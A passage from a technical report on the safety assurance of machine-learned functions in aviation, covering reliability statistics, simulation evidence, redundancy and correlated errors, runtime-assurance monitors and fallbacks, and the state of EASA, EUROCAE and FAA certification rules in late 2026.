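A rate of one in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Katz and colleagues put the world's jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, which gives a sense of scale:

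| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Equivalent in world jet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 21 minutes |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 35 hours |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 5 months |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 40 years |

A test programme could accumulate the hours in the first row, and a large fleet in service could accumulate those in the second. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the last row would require 4.7 billion hours.

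Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They added that running several separately written programs does not solve the problem, because developers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which takes just as much testing. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that if a failure-free run of t hours is the only evidence about a system, the chance that it will survive another t hours is only about one half.

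So the problem predates AI, but developers of learned functions have less process evidence to offer in place of test hours. The 3/n bound also holds only if the test conditions match those in service and the system stays the same, so strictly speaking, a developer who retrains a network has to start counting test hours again.

Simulation is faster than flight, but Katz and colleagues point out that a near-collision with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would still take billions of simulated encounters to measure. Importance sampling reduces the number. Engineers simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and correct for this afterwards:

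estimated failure probability = (1/N) · Σ 1(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here 1(xᵢ) is 1 if encounter xᵢ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p is the encounter's real probability and q its probability in the simulation. Suppose slow climbs make up one in 1,000 real encounters but half of the simulated ones. Each failure during a slow climb then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a failure. The method works well when engineers know roughly which encounters are dangerous. If a network fails in an encounter that looks harmless and that they seldom simulate, they may never see that failure, and the estimate will then be too low.

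### From image accuracy to hazard rate

A camera function that makes one decision a second and is right 99.9% of the time makes 3.6 errors an hour on average. The limit for a major failure condition is one per 100,000 hours. These figures can't be compared directly, because a single wrong decision may have no effect on the aircraft.

The effect depends largely on how the errors are grouped. An average of 3.6 errors an hour could mean isolated errors, and a filter that combines several seconds of images would remove most of these. The same average could mean 36 consecutive errors every ten hours. A short filter would not remove a run lasting 36 seconds, in which an aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres.

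Such runs are likely, as the side marking at Grant County showed, because successive images are of nearly the same scene. The images therefore lack the independence of fair coin tosses, where one toss does not influence the next and nothing affects both.

Pai's emergency braking system shows how to work from a hazard rate down to an image. The failure condition is minor, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allows the system to miss a sign on 4 flights in 10,000, and Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs. The system misses a sign after 7 or more misses in 12 images, so if p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the requirement is

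Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ < 0.0002

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

A network that is right on 99.9% of images would still miss five times as many signs as the limit allows if all its errors came from missing every image of one sign in 1,000. Its error rate per image would be only a hundredth of what Pai permits.

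For this reason, testers should count encounters with a sign instead of images, so twelve images of the same sign count as one encounter. By the 3/n rule, they would need 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign to show that the rate is below 2 in 10,000.

The same reasoning gives a general way to estimate a hazard rate:

hazard rate = (triggers per hour) × (chance that a trigger causes a long enough run of errors) × (chance that nothing stops the run in time)

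Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft meets dense fog on approach once in 100 flight hours, the network is wrong throughout one in 50 of those approaches, and the crew or another system fails to step in in one in 1,000 of those cases. The hazard rate is then 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 in 10 million flight hours. The formula doesn't include image accuracy. It also omits triggers that nobody has identified, so the result is a lower bound unless engineers add an allowance for them.

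### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on the ones its developers measured. It would be very useful here, because it needs no knowledge of how the network works. Pai uses a standard one, Hoeffding's inequality. If R is the true error rate and R̂ the error rate on η independent samples, then

P(|R − R̂| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

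To keep this probability below δ, a developer needs at least

η = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the gap between the 0.124 that the system can tolerate and the required 0.1, which gives 26,393 samples. That is feasible, although they have to be independent. If each encounter with a sign counts as one sample, the developer needs 26,393 encounters, or more than 316,000 images at 12 per encounter.

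The formula becomes impractical for rarer failures, because the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the precision. For ε = 10⁻⁵ it requires 38 billion samples, whereas the 3/n rule would require only 300,000 if none of them failed. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it holds for any error rate, including 50%, where random variation is much greater than near zero.

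The bound is looser still if a developer wants to rely on the training data. Training picks one network from an enormous number of possible ones, and the chosen network may fit those examples partly by luck. The simplest correction allows for all M networks that training could have produced:

ε = √( (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2η) )

A network the size of one from ACAS Xu has 13,000 parameters. If each is 32 bits, M is 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰. With a million independent training examples, ε is 0.38, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate on new inputs is within 38 percentage points of the rate in training. For a network with 3.6 million parameters, ε is above 6, so the bound is uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

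In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained tighter bounds of roughly 16% to 22% for small networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, when the measured error was around 3%. This was an advance in theory, but the bounds were still far above the rates in aviation. All of these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same mix of conditions as the samples, and they limit the average error, not the length of a run of errors.

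### From simulation to flight

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators. ACAS X is the best example of connecting such evidence to real flying, because engineers built statistical models of encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Lee and colleagues report that ACAS X had about 17% fewer near-collisions than TCAS in one set of more than 75 million simulated encounters.

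In the flight tests that Katz and colleagues describe, the team flew 279 scripted encounters during development and used them to correct the simulation tools, find performance problems and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. Later, crews flew with the system across the United States for nine months. These flights showed that the alerts about nearby traffic and the software for tracking other aircraft needed changes, which the simulations had not been enough to establish.

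The team used the flight tests to check the simulator, not to measure the collision rate. Even if all 279 encounters had been independent and free of failures, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on that rate at about 1% per encounter. The team then used the simulator to run the large number of encounters needed to estimate the rate.

This division of work suits a system whose inputs are a few distances, speeds and angles, which engineers can measure in flight and compare with the simulator. A camera network receives an image, and it may respond to details that no engineer thought to compare. For example, the runway detector trained on X-Plane images did poorly on images from every other source.

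A simple inequality shows the difficulty:

P_flight(failure) ≤ P_simulator(failure) + D

D is the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in flight and its probability in the simulator. D would have to be below 10⁻⁵ to support a claim of 10⁻⁵. For images it is probably close to 1, because a program could easily learn to tell simulated pictures from real ones. To apply a failure rate from simulation to flight, engineers therefore have to show that the network responds to simulated and real images in the same way, rather than that the simulated images are realistic.

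One way to test this would be to record real approaches, recreate each image in the simulator from the same position and in the same light, and compare the network's outputs for the real and simulated images. Close agreement over many approaches would support using simulation for the conditions recorded, but not for other conditions, such as snow if no recorded approach included it.

Failures found in simulation carry over to the real aircraft more easily than failure rates do. If a simulated strip of paint diverts the aircraft, engineers can paint a similar strip on a closed taxiway and see how the real camera and network respond. If the simulation produces no failures, they have no specific case to test in this way.

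## Redundancy, monitors and fallbacks in flight

Aircraft designers assume that any part may fail, so they install several units and compare their outputs, or provide a fallback. They developed both methods mainly for parts that break one at a time. A learned function can be wrong when nothing has broken, and all its copies can be wrong at the same time.

### Three units and a vote

Suppose three units each estimate an aircraft's position during landing, and a voter accepts an answer if at least two of them agree on it. Each unit is wrong on one landing in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same landing is

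3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or 3 in a million. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is lower still, because two wrong units may give different answers, and the voter can then report that it has no majority.

If a tenth of each unit's errors have a cause that affects all three units, such as misleading paint on the runway, all three will be wrong together on one landing in 10,000. That is more than 30 times the rate for independent errors. The voter gives no warning, because the units agree. In this example, shared errors would matter less than independent ones only if they made up fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of each unit's errors.

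If three copies of one frozen network receive the same image, they make the same errors, so voting among them protects only against hardware faults. Giving each copy its own camera helps if the error depends on the viewing angle. Using separately trained networks may help more, but not if the same conditions are missing from all their training data.

AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from an aerospace research group whose project team included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, describes how designers run conventional software on several computers to protect against hardware failures. They rely on the development process to remove errors from the software itself, but AVSI warns that this reliance may not be justified for learned functions. AVSI also finds it unclear how to make two or three neural networks independent enough for voting to work.

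### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether developing programs separately makes their errors independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

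The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent.

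Some programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which they had already corrected based on an earlier experiment.

The programs were short and all did the same task, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton showing that several versions can improve reliability even without independence. In the landing example, voting still cuts the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The danger is that a designer assumes the versions fail independently and claims a rate of 3 in a million.

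Programs can fail together even if their developers have nothing in common, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) traces this explanation to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. Let θ be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that fail on a given input. The chance that two programs picked at random both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs:

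E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the rate under independence. The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one landing in 100 is so difficult that each of the three units has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the units are never wrong on the other 99. Each unit is still wrong on one landing in 1,000 overall. But at least two are wrong together on 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) of all landings, or about 3 in 10,000, which is almost a hundred times the figure for independent errors. For camera networks trained mostly by day, night landings could be the difficult ones.

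### Shared errors among trained models

Most recent measurements come from language models, because researchers can easily give many of them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. If each model had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, their answers would have matched a third of the time. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Agreement was substantial in general, and greater between more accurate models.

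In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote gives no way to tell which one.

Buying redundant models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the probes for two models gave the same wrong answer 8.4% of the time when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 9.8% and 8.9%.

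None of these percentages applies directly to cameras on aircraft. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) covers a closer task, object detection, and proposes measures of how reliable a group of detectors is. Theory is of little help so far. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes mathematical bounds on error correlation as desirable even for simple models. Developers therefore have to measure shared errors by running their networks on the same encounters, including many difficult ones.

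They also need to choose the measure carefully. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if errors were independent. In the example with a tenth of errors shared, voting removes about 898 of every 1,000 errors, but would remove 997 if they were independent. Its effectiveness is therefore 90%, which looks good even though the remaining error rate is more than 30 times the rate expected under independence.

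Comparing units is more useful when the aircraft can do without the function. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two different programs run on separate processors. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely. Paul and colleagues' runway-alignment system also has a rule for when its three cameras disagree. Such rules don't need a majority, but they miss errors that all the units share.

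### How runtime assurance works

In runtime assurance, a designer surrounds one function with simpler, trusted equipment that takes over before the aircraft reaches a limit. The standards body ASTM International published its first standard on this, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the design from the draft of that edition, which they helped to write:

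1. The complex function, here the learned one, calculates a command.
2. An input manager checks sensor data for consistency before the trusted parts use them.
3. A safety monitor compares the function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both with set limits.
4. A switch passes on the learned function's command until the monitor selects a fallback.
5. A recovery function, the fallback, keeps the aircraft in a safe state or brings it back to one.

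The limit at which the monitor acts has to leave enough room for the recovery. For example, suppose a learned function steers an uncrewed cargo aircraft that must not fly over a town. The fallback turns the aircraft away with a bank angle φ. In still air, if the aircraft flies straight at the boundary, the monitor has to act at a distance of at least

d = v·t + v²/(g·tan φ) + e

where v is the speed, t the time needed to detect the problem and start the turn, g the acceleration due to gravity and e the possible position error. At 30 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, a 30-degree bank and an error of 10 metres, d is 45 + 159 + 10, or 214 metres. At twice the speed it is about 736 metres, so a monitor that checks only distance would act too late for a fast aircraft or needlessly early for a slow one.

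The standard's examples include a similar arrangement. The German Aerospace Center studied a low-altitude cargo aircraft with a monitor that ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach a populated area. In another example, the fallback protects an aircraft from a machine-learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls.

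Designers have to check that, at every point in the range where the learned function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation there. They also have to decide when the learned function may take control again after a fallback. If it can do so as soon as the aircraft is back inside the monitor's limit, control may switch back and forth every few seconds.

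The monitor, switch and fallback need the design assurance level that the whole function requires, so all three need level A in a level A function. ASTM's approach is meant to allow a learned function that lacks the usual development evidence. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that current practice would still require a learned function inside a level A system to meet at least level C, and the monitor to detect every failure of the function in all operating conditions. They doubt that anyone can show that a monitor does this for a learned function.

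### Monitors on inputs

An input monitor is meant to detect conditions in which the network may be wrong. The simplest kind uses conventional sensors to check that the aircraft is inside the ODD. For instance, a light sensor could stop a daytime network from operating at night. This works for conditions that engineers have listed, but a light sensor would not have caught the errors that the side marking at Grant County caused in clear morning light.

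Detectors of unfamiliar input compare each new image with the training data. One common method records the activity z in a late layer of the network for every training image, then calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values usually vary together. For a new image, the detector calculates

D = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

and raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold. A large D means that the activity is unusual even after allowing for normal variation. Another method, SCOD, which Cofer includes in a list of tools for trustworthy machine learning, looks at the weights. It estimates whether changes to the weights that would hardly affect the answers on the training data would greatly affect the answer to the new image. If so, the training data say little about what that answer should be.

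Measured alarm rates for such detectors on aircraft are hard to find. In 2017, Liang, Li and Srikant tested detectors on small photographs, setting the threshold so that each detector wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images. A basic detector that used the network's own confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, and their improved version missed 4.3%. Those unfamiliar images came from a different collection of photographs, and the change in a known runway's appearance in thin fog might be harder to detect.

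Even the better rates would cause problems in flight. If a detector checks one image a second during a 60-second approach, a 5% false-alarm rate means three false alarms per approach on average. Designers could require five alarms in a row before the system responds, but at 70 metres per second the aircraft covers about 350 metres in that time. The detector would also miss about 4 failures per 100,000 landings if the network failed on one landing in 1,000 and 4.3% of those failures went undetected.

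Fenn and colleagues note that many of these detectors are themselves learned, so they need their own evidence that they work. A detector that uses the same images or layers as the network it monitors may also fail when that network does. Operators could find cases the detectors missed by comparing records across a fleet, but only after the flights.

### Monitors on outputs

An output monitor can check whether an answer is in range and consistent with earlier answers, without needing a description of the weather or the scene. If a camera network places the aircraft 1 metre left of the centreline and one second later 6 metres right, the aircraft would have had to move sideways at 7 metres per second, and a conventional check can reject this. Such a check would also have detected when the ACAS Xu prototype replaced a left turn with a strong right turn, though it would need a rule for telling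 a wrong reversal from a necessary one.

An error that starts early and changes slowly passes these checks. A plausible number also passes, even if the network produced it from an image that fog had turned entirely grey. Fenn and colleagues add that designers have trouble defining a safe output for a monitor that has no information about the input.

A designer can replace an uncertain answer with a cautious one instead of switching to a fallback. For example, the system could assume an icy surface whenever a network's estimate of runway friction is too uncertain. This works only if the network's uncertainty estimate rises when the network fails, which did not happen consistently on the foggy approaches to Charlotte.

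### Monitors on the aircraft

A monitor can also check the aircraft's flight path rather than the learned function. AVSI gives the example of an autopilot that uses a network to classify images. If the aircraft must stay a safe distance from other objects, a monitor can check that distance without verifying that the network classified the images correctly.

Fenn and colleagues consider the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, and cite an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft. Such a system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up if the pilot hasn't done so when it is almost too late to avoid a crash. It works regardless of why the aircraft is heading for the ground, but it relies on a correct position and map, and it handles only one hazard.

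Collins Aerospace applied the idea to a learned collision-avoidance planner. Its *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states the aim that any surprises left in the learned component should have no effect on safety. In the demonstration Cofer describes, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route. Trusted software predicted where both routes and the other aircraft would go, then chose a plan. The engineers tried various encounters, a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. The defective network tested the monitor directly, but engineers can prepare for a defect they planted themselves.

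Two monitors can also issue conflicting commands. For example, a terrain monitor might command a climb while a traffic monitor commands a descent. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore want designers to set clear priorities so that the switch always receives a single selection. AVSI goes further and asks for analysis showing that simultaneous interventions cannot combine harmfully.

### Safety nets for a complete table

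For a few functions, engineers can find all the network's errors in advance, so the system does not need to recognise them in flight. Christensen and colleagues did this for simplified versions of the ACAS X tables. Their safety net is a stored list of these errors, which the system checks before it uses the network.

The method requires a table with a correct answer for every listed situation, and the table has to be short enough to check in full. The researchers trained the networks on the whole table and tested them on the same table. This would normally be a serious mistake, but here the network only has to memorise the table. A poor network is also acceptable, because it just makes the list of exceptions longer. The results of the August 2026 study were:

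| | Turn advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Listed situations | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 megabytes | 1.4 megabytes |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.5 megabytes | 221.4 megabytes |

Both systems took less than 0.1 milliseconds per decision on a desktop computer, and ACAS X needs one decision a second. When the researchers compared different network designs, the turn networks typically got a larger share of their table wrong than the climb and descent networks, although the final turn networks did better. Christensen and colleagues think the jump in angle from −180 to +180 degrees was probably part of the reason, and they suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump. Bak and Tran also suspected that the jump was part of the reason.

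The memory saving is uncertain because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 gigabytes that a table-based ACAS X needs, while their own simplified tables are far smaller. If a computer stored only the best advice for each listed situation, at one byte each, the turn table would take about 2 megabytes and the climb table about 35, each less than the safety net that replaces it. More compact storage could cut the climb system to an estimated 20 megabytes. A full ACAS Xu table would have roughly 20,000 times as many situations per network, and the study does not show how large a safety net for it would be.

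Real situations also fall between the listed ones. The system then uses the nearest listed situation, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring entries, so the system and the tables may give different advice. Damour and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2021 by proving agreement throughout each region between entries, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

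Fenn and colleagues argue that this kind of design mainly saves memory and power and does not add safety. The aircraft needs both the network and the stored answers, so both require the full assurance level. Christensen and colleagues answer that the exhaustive comparison supplies the evidence for the network and leaves no generalisation error at the listed points. This argument is strong for a table of avoidance advice, but it cannot help the runway-camera network, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct answer.

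### The FAA's questions

The FAA wants research on three questions about runtime assurance, including whether designers have built the model behind the monitor correctly. The formula for the cargo aircraft assumed still air. With a wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the town, the aircraft drifts while it turns, and the distance it needs rises from 214 to about 320 metres. A monitor built on the still-air formula could therefore work as specified but let the aircraft cross the boundary.

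The FAA also asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. Often the reason is that the backup does the job less well. Ending a cargo flight keeps people in the town safe, but an aircraft that always did so would never deliver its cargo. A fallback may also be safe only if the aircraft uses it rarely. One go-around is routine, but if fog sets off the monitor on every approach, repeated go-arounds use up fuel.

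Efficiency is another reason to use a network where a conventional method exists, since Cofer notes that networks can save memory or computing time. This reason holds if the fallback is smaller than the conventional method or stores only the exceptions, but not if it is the full method, because the aircraft then has to carry both. If the benefit is a smoother ride or lower fuel consumption, designers can make the conventional system the primary one, as the FAA hints. AVSI describes an arrangement in which the learned function only adjusts what the conventional system does, and the monitor removes the adjustment if it becomes unsafe.

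Engineers also need to know how far they can trust the backup's guarantee. Suppose a learned function creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 flight hours, and the limit is one accident in 10 million hours. The monitor and fallback together may then fail in at most one in 10,000 such situations. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 30,000 independent interventions without a failure. Engineers can produce interventions quickly in a simulator by feeding in wrong commands, but the conditions must also be realistic, because ice or a strong gust might both cause the learned function's error and make recovery harder.

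The FAA planned to study one approach to monitoring AI in operation by the end of 2025. The June 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still recommends more research into real-time monitoring.

### When only the learned function can see

Some functions, such as finding runways, aircraft and obstacles in images, have no conventional equivalent that works well enough. Cofer describes perception as both a strength of neural networks and their hardest use to verify. A simple fallback cannot perform these functions if the network fails, and a simple monitor cannot check whether the network has detected everything.

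Missed objects are the hardest case. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method that enlarges the box a network draws around each detected object, so that the box is sure to contain the whole object. But if the network misses an aircraft on the runway, there is no box to enlarge. A monitor that checks the distance to obstacles has the same problem, because it needs the obstacles' positions. Fenn and colleagues call this requirement circular, because assuring perception requires perception that is already assured.

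AVSI suggests a monitor that observes a network's internal data and compares them with a reference model or earlier recordings. This is possible only if engineers can say which internal values indicate safe behaviour, and they usually can't for a large image network.

A monitor that uses a different kind of sensor does not depend on the camera's images. Radar may detect an aircraft that a camera-based system misses in fog. Transponder signals can also reveal aircraft, but not vehicles or animals without transponders. On an approach, satellite navigation can check the camera's position estimate. But visual landing is most valuable where satellite signals are jammed or the airport has no landing aids, and the monitor has the least to compare the camera with in those conditions.

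Designers can also choose a fallback that doesn't depend on seeing the runway. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and an aircraft on approach can climb away on a known safe path, but the monitor still has to trigger the fallback in time. An aircraft descending on a 3-degree path at 70 metres per second takes about eight seconds to touch down from a height of 30 metres. If it can't climb away safely below that height, and no other sensor or pilot can guide the landing, the network has no fallback for those eight seconds and its own error rate has to meet the safety limit.

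## Development and in-service rules for learned functions

When neither a monitor nor a fallback can compensate for a network's errors, the case for its safety depends mostly on how its developers built and tested it. DO-178C specifies that kind of evidence for conventional software, and EASA has proposed learning assurance as the counterpart for learned functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a definition of learning assurance as the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished function must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise and be robust.

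### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side, from aircraft to code, and tests back up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The runway-camera function would go through this W in six stages.

The developer first defines the requirements and the ODD. If the requirements set an accuracy limit of two metres, they must also limit how often the network may exceed it, and the ODD must list the runways, light, weather and camera positions for which both limits apply. This stage targets out-of-distribution errors, because the ODD determines which conditions the data must include and when the crew must not use the function. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) uses a hazard assessment and fault tree to derive level C and a limit of one failure in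 10,000 approaches for a runway detector. The limit is set per approach instead of per flight hour because the detector works only on approach.

EASA wants developers to set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data, and then to check the data against them. These checks should expose missing conditions, wrong or poisoned labels, and features that happen to accompany the right answer, such as a stripe that is nearly always the centreline. The runway detector's developers gave outside labelling companies exact instructions and inspected a random sample of each batch. They also trained the detector on every runway where it would be used. Developers must also keep test data separate from training data. Successive frames are nearly identical, so developers have to divide the data by approach rather than by image, or they will test the network on near-copies of its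 training images.

During training, the main dangers are a loss or reward that favours the wrong behaviour and a network that memorises its examples. EASA expects developers to document every step from raw data to final model, so that engineers can look for the cause of an odd output. The training software needs qualification only if the developer relies on it as evidence that the model is safe, and EASA prefers evidence about the frozen model.

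The developer then verifies the trained model on the separate test data, looking for robustness failures and for errors concentrated in one part of the ODD. One of EASA's objectives at this stage is to provide a quantified generalisation bound. The standard bounds are too loose to be informative for large networks, so this objective is hard to meet as written. EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, has looked for practical ways to meet it.

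So far the network has run only on the developer's computers. An aircraft computer is smaller, so engineers may have to store each weight less precisely. With 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, for example, a weight of −0.037 becomes −0.039. Most of these rounding errors cancel out, but the network could still give a different answer on the aircraft than in the laboratory. EASA therefore wants developers to document every conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour.

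In the second verification, testers run the same inputs through the original and the converted network and compare the outputs. They then test the network with the real camera, monitor and other equipment. This can reveal problems that were absent from a folder of test images, such as a delay between the picture and the estimate, a lens that distorts differently, or errors in many successive frames. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that testers can't confirm that the installed model matches the trained one by checking software or hardware items one at a time.

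### European rules in December 2026

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

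Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Web searches in early December found neither.

Meanwhile, EASA can approve individual systems through special conditions and similar project documents based on its concept papers. At first, it will accept only models trained by supervised learning on data collected beforehand, and it won't accept any learned item at level A or B. A developer also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

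Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, goes beyond these limits to cover reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stored facts and rules. The consultation ended in August, but EASA still labels the paper "Proposed". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes two ideas directly relevant to unexpected behaviour.

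The operational design domain (ODD) can act as a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least establish that it occurred under conditions the developer had declared and tested. This helps an investigation but is much weaker than a trace. The side marking at Grant County misled a network in clear morning light on an ordinary runway, conditions that most developers would have put inside the ODD.

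The other idea is to give credit for lives saved. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The argument for this is that certification has traditionally counted only the harm a system might do, which can keep beneficial systems off aircraft. One objection is that a system can improve safety overall and still have a dangerous mode, as with collision-avoidance equipment that prevents many collisions but causes a few. With a lower assurance level, the developer would have to do less of the work that might find that mode.

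### The joint standard

Regulations state what a developer must show, and industry standards usually supply the accepted way to show it. For learned functions, that standard is to be ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. The committee that wrote the earlier statement of concerns is writing it. The committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), limits the first issue to frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. The first issue covers air traffic systems as well as aircraft, but leaves out information security and human factors.

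The draft's main new unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the processing of their inputs and outputs. For the taxiing network described earlier, the constituent would include the software that crops the image and averages the brightest pixels. This is sensible because a cropping mistake would give even a perfectly trained network inputs unlike any in its training data.

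Publication has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. By August the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and had moved the date to June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The document is still a draft, and the committee next meets on 7 December. The worked examples, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, have moved to mid-2027, as has a study of what reinforcement learning would require. Developers of learned controllers will therefore have no standard of their own for some time after that.

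The delay matters to EASA because it wants to use the standard in its rulemaking. The FAA has a different concern, which is that the draft concentrates on how developers work and too little on the model they end up with. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to turn into requirements and evidence:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the correct answers in the data
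- behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- expected error when the model is in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs

The FAA's concern is justified, since a team could follow every step, keep perfect records and still produce a network that steers by the wrong stripe. But the FAA's list also has a gap, because it defines unintended behaviour as what the model does with inputs outside the ODD. By that definition, the side-marking error would count as part of the expected error, and averaging could make it look negligible.

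### The US route

The FAA has worked on individual projects before writing general guidance. For each new question, the agency and the applicant agree on what evidence is needed and record it in an issue paper, a document written for that project. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude network was a deliberately low-risk trial of this process. The risk is low because the pilot decides whether to follow the network's recommendation. The network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. The issue paper for this network describes an agreed means of compliance for several of the FAA's technical standard orders.

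The FAA roadmap extends this approach to the whole field. It recommends that companies start with frozen models in less critical functions, or on experimental aircraft and small drones, and move to more critical uses as experience accumulates. In 2024 the agency thought that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical frozen systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It expected systems that keep learning to remain in early research for more than three years.

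An American applicant can therefore get an answer about one function without waiting for a general rule, but other companies can't treat that answer as a rule. The FAA says uncertainty about which methods are acceptable is a barrier to bringing products to market.

In the roadmap, the FAA promised several papers that would reduce the uncertainty. It planned to draft two by the end of 2024: a policy statement asking applicants to disclose early any use of AI, and a memo listing points to settle in issue papers. Position papers on particular uses were to follow in early 2026, and advisory circulars at an unspecified date. Web searches in early December 2026 found none of these documents. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September, although the agency may have circulated some earlier or shown them only to applicants.

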